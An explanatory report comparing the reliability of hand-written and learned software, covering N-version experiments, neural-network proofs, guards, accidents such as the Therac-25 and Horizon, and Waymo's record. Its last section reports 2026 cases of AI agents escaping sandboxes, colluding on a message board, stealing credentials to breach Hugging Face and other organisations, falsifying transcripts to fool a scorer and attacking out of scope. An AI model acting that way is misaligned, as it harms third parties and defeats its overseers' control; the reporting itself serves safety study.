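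Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program's job was to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared every output with that of a separate program they had checked carefully.

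Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided about 127 times. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Several programmers also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They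 concluded only that voting might help less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the same specification with 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language hardly helped. Shape of Code's figures imply that at least 416 of those 429 inputs caused two or more programs to fail in each of the three languages.

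Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in the million tests, and the average group of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of all possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once, so most of the theoretical benefit was lost.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar loss across 224 contest problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the expected gain.

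However, programs do not always fail together. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because the compilers represent programs internally in very different ways, and most of the bugs were in the stages that use those representations. But a lack of observed shared failures is weak evidence that a system is extremely reliable. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate about three shared failures in ten billion hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

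### Proofs about neural networks

The code that runs a neural network is usually short, and programmers could prove that it multiplies and adds correctly. That proof would not show that the network gives good answers, because its behaviour depends on the weights. A useful proof has to cover the combined effect of all the weights.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford did this for 45 small networks designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "turn strongly left" or "no turn needed". One of the properties they specified was that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "no turn needed".

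Each network has 300 artificial neurons that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once the verifier fixes which neurons output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy for a computer to check. But there are 2^300 possible patterns, more than 10^90, so the verifier has to rule out huge numbers of them at once. For example, if a neuron's input is positive for every aircraft position under consideration, the verifier can ignore every pattern in which that neuron outputs zero. The verifier proved many of the properties, ran out of time on some and found inputs that violated others.

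These proofs show that the network will give certain advice in certain situations, but whether two aircraft will miss each other also depends on how the aircraft respond to it. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Later researchers showed that rounding can make a network fail on an input for which verification software has classified it as safe.

The tools have improved greatly since then, and by 2026 they can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but the property they prove is usually much narrower. For example, they might show that no change below a certain size to one photograph's pixels will alter the network's label for it. Such a proof covers an enormous number of slightly altered versions of that photograph, but it does not cover other photographs or show that the original label was correct.

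Small changes to an input can cause errors in practice. In a 2019 letter to Communications of the ACM, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun described tests of the software that Baidu's Apollo self-driving system used to detect obstacles with a laser scanner. They started with scans from Apollo's training data, which normally contained more than 100,000 points each, and added ten random points outside the driving area. The extra points should not have made the system miss an obstacle, but in 27 of 1,000 tests it missed one on the road. A single added point, which a speck in the air could produce, was enough to cause 24 of these failures, and two points were enough to cause the other three.

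Zhou and Sun saw this as a case against using machine learning where failure would be disastrous. The result is troubling because the inputs were almost identical to the training data, so the usual warning about unfamiliar inputs does not apply. The tests show that the fault exists, but they do not measure how dangerous it is. The 2.7 per cent failure rate is for ten added points. If only one of the ten points in each of the 24 cases could cause the failure by itself, the rate for a single random point would be about 0.24 per cent. A car also scans the road several times a second, so missing an obstacle in one scan does not necessarily cause a crash.

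The software engineer David Parnas had written to the magazine earlier that year to argue for skilled programmers instead of neural networks, partly because people can verify and debug the programs they write. In his reply to Zhou and Sun, he went further, saying that the danger exists whenever developers do not know exactly what their program will do. He had heard researchers boast that their networks surprised them, and thought that "a good engineer would feel shame not pride". But he admitted that engineers rarely know exactly what complicated hand-written systems will do either. GCC and LLVM would fail his standard, and seL4 would come close to meeting it. His standard therefore supports small, well-structured programs, but most hand-written software is neither.

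### What the specification leaves out

To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, someone would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which pictures show a pedestrian. If they could write that definition as a program, they would have little need for the network. For tasks like this, the difficulty of writing the definition rules out both hand-programming and a complete proof.

Developers can still specify parts of the task. Zhou and Sun knew, without defining an obstacle, that a speck elsewhere should not make a detected obstacle disappear. The properties for ACAS Xu also covered only part of the task. For a language model, developers can require every answer to be in a certain format or every program it writes to run without crashing. They cannot easily define sound medical advice or a fair summary mathematically, and that difficulty would remain even if a verifier could handle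 a network of any size.

A specification can also be precise but wrong. The description of the PowerPC processor omitted one limit, so CompCert's proof was valid for a processor without that limit. Deciding whether a specification is at fault can be hard. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the mistakes shared by the anti-missile programs came from ambiguities or gaps in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI agents and traced most of the errors to its weaknesses.

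Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a policy brief from Delft University of Technology, argues that safety can't be specified for a model alone because it is a property of the whole system of machines, people and procedures. He draws on the later work of Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight. A highly reliable facial-recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute people. A weather model can be wrong fairly often without endangering anyone, because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to respond when the weather changes suddenly.

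Engineers should therefore first decide what must not happen in a particular setting, then work out what each component has to do to prevent it. Dobbe concludes that nobody can make any claim about safety without a stated context of use, and he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it to write jokes or calculate drug doses, and so cannot say which errors would be dangerous.

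This is a good objection to describing a general-purpose model as safe without qualification. But a hospital can supply the context later by deciding that the model may draft letters and a doctor must read each one before it is sent. The hospital can analyse that use even though the model could do many other things. The same reasoning applies to hand-written software. seL4 can run in a drone or a pacemaker, and the proof that it meets its specification does not make either device safe.

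Dobbe also argues for avoiding general-purpose models in critical settings because nobody understands how they work well enough to design around their failures. He would often prefer a simpler model or a different solution. His argument is more persuasive where a simpler tool can do the job. If none can, the practical question is whether people can limit the harm from a component they do not understand.

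### Guards around learned components

One way to limit the harm is to let the learned component propose actions and have a small hand-written program, the guard, overrule any that could be dangerous. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and takes a tenth of a second to start braking. It covers 2 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while braking, so it needs 27 metres to stop. If the guard always starts braking before the distance to a stationary obstacle falls below what the car needs at its current speed, the car will stop in time whatever the learned component proposes.

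Engineers can prove this without examining any weights, because the proof depends only on the guard and a few facts about the car. But the guarantee requires those facts to be true. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 102 metres to stop. The guard also relies on the obstacle being detected. If a learned system processes the laser scans and a speck makes it miss the obstacle, the guard will do nothing, even though the proof is correct.

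A guard works best when a few reliable measurements can describe the danger, as with a limit on a boiler's temperature or a pump's dose. A guard that had to detect bad legal advice would have to be nearly as capable as the model it was checking, so in practice it would probably be another learned system. A guard can also be so restrictive that it makes the whole system useless. For example, if a specification only forbids collisions, a car can meet it by never moving.

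### Programs and proofs written by AI

General-purpose models can also write programs and prove them correct. As with the planning puzzles, a separate program checks every step, so the result can be trusted even if the model is unreliable, as long as the checker is sound. Majority voting among AI-written programs does not give the same assurance, because several programs can share a mistake and outvote a correct one.

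In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on "vericoding", which means writing programs from formal specifications and proving that they meet them. Their benchmark contained more than 12,000 specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed to make proofs largely automatic, 44 per cent of those in a verified form of Rust and 27 per cent of those in Lean, which usually requires more detailed proofs. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures do not exactly measure the languages' relative difficulty. Most tasks were also far smaller than an operating-system kernel. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger example. A general-purpose model had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean, with a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original.

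If this method can handle larger programs, it will weaken the economic case against proof. Spending 25 person-years on seL4 was reasonable for a kernel that many devices might use, but few companies could justify that effort for ordinary software. A program that a model writes this way also has explicit rules that people can read and a computer can verify. Someone who prefers hand-programming for its reliability could therefore get much of what they want by using a general-purpose learning machine as the programmer.

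People would still have to check that the specification matched what they wanted. The theorem about zlib would also hold for a program that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged. A model that writes the specification as well as the program and the proof could make the task easier by leaving out a difficult requirement, and the checker would accept the result.

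## Field records of hand-programmed and learned systems

Very little of the hand-written software in use has been proved correct. For the rest, the best evidence of reliability is how it has performed in service, though accidents produce far more documents than years of uneventful operation. Investigators have described four failures in particular detail, and each involved a different kind of fault.

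### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Two patients died of their overdoses, and a third, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his overdose. No official body investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*), so the details come from lawsuits and regulators' files.

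The machine needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger for X-rays than for electron treatment, with a target and a filter in the beam's path. In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, mistakenly typed "x" for X-ray and quickly changed it to "e". The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets, but a fault made it check for changes only during the first part of that time. It missed the correction and fired the stronger beam with no target or filter in place. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue. Programmers call such a fault a race condition because the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

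A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, the following January. While preparing a treatment, the program made repeated passes through a routine, adding one to a counter each time. If the counter was zero, the program skipped its check of the position of the turntable that carried the target. The counter could not exceed 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator pressed "set" at exactly one of those moments.

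An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault as the machine in Tyler. Students at a teaching centre in Chicago often triggered it, but this only blew fuses, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam off. AECL had left many such interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The deaths therefore resulted from code faults and from the removal of the equipment that would have made those faults harmless. Thirty years later, Leveson reported in the review *The Therac-25* that the hardware backups still in use were often controlled by software.

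AECL's estimates of the risk were unreliable. Its safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but it excluded programming errors. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company blamed a switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. It also admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Staff in Yakima later relied on the claim of improved safety when they decided that an overdose could not have caused an earlier patient's burns.

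### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator, begins its account of the company's failure with a function that the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 they wrote a replacement that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers.

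When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. Technicians made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began running the old function too. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades, and the company lost over $460 million. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. The SEC described these as an opportunity to fix the problem, but nobody acted on them. The faults were abandoned code, a careless installation and the lack of a procedure for halting the program.

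This was a loss of control, although the program had no goal, unlike an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The failure supports Wiener's warning about speed and shows that the milder kind of loss of control can happen even with a narrow, hand-programmed system. An automatic limit on the company's total exposure would probably have ended the trading within minutes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed a Boeing 737 MAX's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing's requirements let the software rely on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two, and let it push the nose down again after the pilots had raised it. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people.

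The US House transportation committee found in its final 2020 report that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The software did what Boeing had specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have prevented either crash.

The repair of MCAS makes a better case for hand-programming. Boeing changed the rules so that MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes the nose down with more force than the pilots can counteract. Engineers could state those changes precisely and test each one. When opponents found KataGo's weakness, its developers had no equivalent rule to rewrite.

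### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it released a file of new detection rules that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

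The company's analysis, released that August, traced the crash to a mismatch between two pieces of its own code, where one was written to receive 21 input values and the other supplied 20. Earlier files had allowed any value in the last position, so the program never needed the missing one. The new file required a comparison with it, and the program read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike also uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the code that failed was hand-written. The company had sent the file to all its customers at once, although releasing it to a few thousand machines first would have revealed the fault.

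Formal verification could have prevented this crash, since a proof like seL4's rules out reading past the end of a list. It could also have exposed the flaw in the Therac-25's counter. It would not have helped with MCAS, or with Knight Capital's failure to install its new program on the eighth server. Leveson and Turner wrote that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as situations that nobody considered, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors. If so, even complete verification would not prevent most such accidents.

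Four disasters cannot show how reliable hand-written software usually is. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture on certification, Thomas (2017) points out that such software is widely used and that accident rates seem acceptable. He leaves open whether the software is really that good or people have been lucky so far.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office scandal did most of its harm through people's trust in a computer. From 1999, Fujitsu's Horizon system kept the accounts of British post office branches, whose managers, the subpostmasters, had to make up any shortfall. Lloyd explains in *Post Office scandal* that defects in the system made money appear to be missing. At Dalmellington in Scotland, a screen froze during an £8,000 cash transfer, and each further key press recorded the transfer again. The system recorded £32,000, so the branch seemed to be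 short of £24,000 that had never existed.

The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, reported that about 1,000 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* says that about 1,000 were prosecuted, of whom 50 to 60 were not convicted, and that about 236 people went to prison. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, also found a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

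English law made it easier to convict subpostmasters using records from Horizon, the Post Office's computer system. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule because it seemed burdensome, and the courts returned to a common-law presumption that computers work correctly unless there is evidence that they do not. A subpostmaster therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might contain it. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust".

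The presumption is a poor guide even for a program that is nearly always right. A system that handles six million transactions a day and gets one in a million wrong makes about 2,200 errors a year. Prosecutors picked branches because they had unexplained shortfalls, which is where Horizon's errors would turn up. So the chance that a given shortfall was an error could be high, even though errors were very rare among all transactions.

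The Ministry of Justice called for evidence in January 2025 on changing the presumption that a computer was working correctly, and stopped taking responses that April. Changing it is difficult because it also covers text messages and breath tests, which courts handle in large numbers and defendants seldom have reason to dispute. The presumption applies to learned programs as well as hand-written ones, so a court could presume that a neural network was working correctly.

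The first volume of the Post Office inquiry's report covered the harm and compensation, and left blame for later. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), which tracks the inquiry's recommendations, was last updated in October 2026. A 2024 law has quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, which also announced an investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon. Police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could be delayed by up to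 five years without more staff (Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*).

### Waymo's crash record

The best-documented learned system in public use is the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo itself publishes the comparison with human drivers below, which counts crashes per million miles regardless of fault.

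| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out motorways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so they weighted each district by its share of Waymo's mileage. They also raised the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

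The choice of benchmark strongly affects the results for individual cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between the 65 per cent reduction in Los Angeles and the 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the human figures. But the overall benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to have no advantage on injuries, and nobody has found an error of that size.

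The figure for serious injuries is less certain because Waymo had only about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" until it has one, so a few late reports could change the total noticeably. Deaths are rarer still, and at the American rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over the whole distance Waymo has recorded.

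The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars, because they are part of the traffic that Waymo joins. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a comparison with taxis, but Waymo knows of no public data on taxi crashes and mileage.

#### Independent checks and recalls

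Waymo's methods have passed peer review in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and anyone can recalculate the results from crash reports that companies must file with the American road-safety regulator. The paper on the first 56.7 million miles reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. Over nearly five times that mileage, the reductions are 93 and 86 per cent. The similarity of the results is reassuring, but Waymo chose the methods both times.

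The reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, it found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The advantage was almost as large against people driving recent models, which partly answers the objection about old cars. Waymo's researchers also took part in this study, so it provides a separate source of data but not a fully independent check on the company.

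Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash statistics. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of term. Five of those incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. In December the company recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. No child had been hurt, so the violations did not affect the crash comparison with human drivers, although a driver who did this regularly would eventually hit someone. The requirement to stop for a school bus is also one of the easier traffic rules to write down.

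Cars that run the same software can also repeat the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars misjudged which way it would move. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they do not all run the same model. Hand-written programs share this weakness. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Releasing changes gradually reduces the risk for both kinds of system.

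### Returning work to fixed rules

A few companies have moved work from language models back to written rules. The clearest public case is Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. The Information reported in December 2025 that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models over the previous year. One of them, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, said that models began to leave out instructions when given more than about eight. Vivint, a home-security company that used Salesforce's AI agents, found that the agents sometimes failed to send customers a satisfaction survey, for no obvious reason. The two companies fixed the problem with a rule that sends the survey every time.

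Salesforce still uses language models. Its newer tools let customers fix the order of certain steps while a model interprets what people write. This division is sensible because "send a survey after every conversation" takes one line of code, and "understand the complaint" cannot be written that way. But Salesforce sells both the agents and the rules that restrain them, and it has published no error rates from before and after the change. Companies also have little reason to announce that an AI project has failed, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence of how often companies return to hand-written rules.

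### Whether the failure rates can be compared

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the amount of use, and neither is available for most hand-programmed systems. Nobody has published the number of treatments that the eleven Therac-25 machines gave. The count of accidents may also be incomplete, because American auditors found in the 1980s that the regulator learned of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Waymo's record is much more complete, because its cars have sensors that detect even slight contact and the law requires the company to report crashes.

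Thomas sets three conditions for using past operation as evidence of future reliability. The future inputs must resemble the past ones, someone must have detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and the software must not have changed. Waymo may not meet the first condition, because it reported in June 2026 that its operating environment had "changed substantially" as it added airports and new cities. It comes close to meeting the second. It fails the third, because it updates its software regularly and its 271.3 million miles cover many versions. By Thomas's standard, those miles do not establish the reliability of the version on the road today. They are better evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has so far produced safe versions. Knight Capital's router would also have failed Thomas's test, as would most software that companies update.

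Waymo's record also depends on more than its learned models. The company has described an onboard check that examines the plans those models produce, and human staff provide guidance when the software cannot determine what to do. Nobody outside the company can tell how many crashes the learned driver would have had without these safeguards. Safeguards also affected the record of AECL's hand-programmed machines, where the same faulty code killed patients in one model but blew fuses in the other. A field record therefore measures the whole system, including its safeguards and operators, and is only indirect evidence about the software.

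The tasks also differ too much for the rates to be compared directly. Crashes per mile, wrong entries per transaction and fatal doses per treatment have no common unit. Waymo's figures compare a largely learned driver with human drivers, and no company runs a large robotaxi service on hand-written driving rules. ECMWF's two forecasting systems, both in daily use, probably offer the closest thing to a fair comparison, but their scores measure the size of forecast errors. No public study reports dangerous failures per hour for a learned and a hand-programmed system doing the same safety-critical job.

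## Tests and incidents in which general-purpose agents exceeded their instructions

General-purpose agents have no service record comparable to Waymo's. The best evidence on whether they stay within their instructions comes from tests, and from incidents in 2026 when agents being tested or trained broke into the computers of real organisations. In the best-documented cases, the testers had told the agents to carry out an attack, but not on those organisations.

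### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents escaped through a flaw in a shared service that supplied them with software. They found login details that other people had left exposed online, and used them between 11 and 13 July to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets with apparent links to cybersecurity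 tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 3.5 per cent took part. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to go ahead.

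Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI describes the agents as seeking solutions from Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Some therefore tried to falsify their transcripts, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of those the investigators evaluated. In every case the investigators saw, the agent reasoned about fooling the scorer, not a person.

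Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. This behavior fits poorly with the theory that almost any goal leads a capable system to protect itself. However, the agents also collected passwords and administrator rights, which fits the related prediction that such systems acquire resources.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The next day, agents found another way to communicate and began looking for material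 on Hugging Face.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. It died down by 13 July, largely because many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI then ended the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, so it faced the problem Wiener described of knowing when to use the off switch.

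### Breaches that Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, but the rate depends heavily on how many runs had a working internet connection, which Anthropic does not give.

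The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, they did have access. Three models responded differently when they found evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
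- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It had noted that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later inferred that the company had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

Automatic security checks at the public software registry removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic found the incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

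Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. That reasonably describes how each attack began, since the prompt contained a false statement, but it is less convincing for the runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but cautions that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. In September it disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

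The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is much less well documented. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites among the targets named in a lawsuit against the company. Neither article explains what the agent's task was, what information it reached or who stopped it, so the case does little to explain why agents exceed their instructions.

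### The Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions directed at real people or organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

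| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no harm from the activity, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

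The table does not give reliable rates for the models. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The five other models took no such actions in their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a true rate of almost 7 per cent would be plausible even if those runs had been independent.

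The share of runs with unsanctioned actions was nearly 2,000 times higher at AISI than in Anthropic's review, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. AISI had given its agents a hard task and an open connection, while Anthropic reviewed many tests that were mostly uneventful. Neither figure measures how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

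AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model at the time, on simulated targets before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked even after AISI had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

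OpenAI reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be right, because AISI had turned off the usual safeguards and was looking for one kind of violation. AISI also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. How models rank on obedience therefore depends a good deal on the test.

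In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes acted without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh the model's persistence against its obedience.

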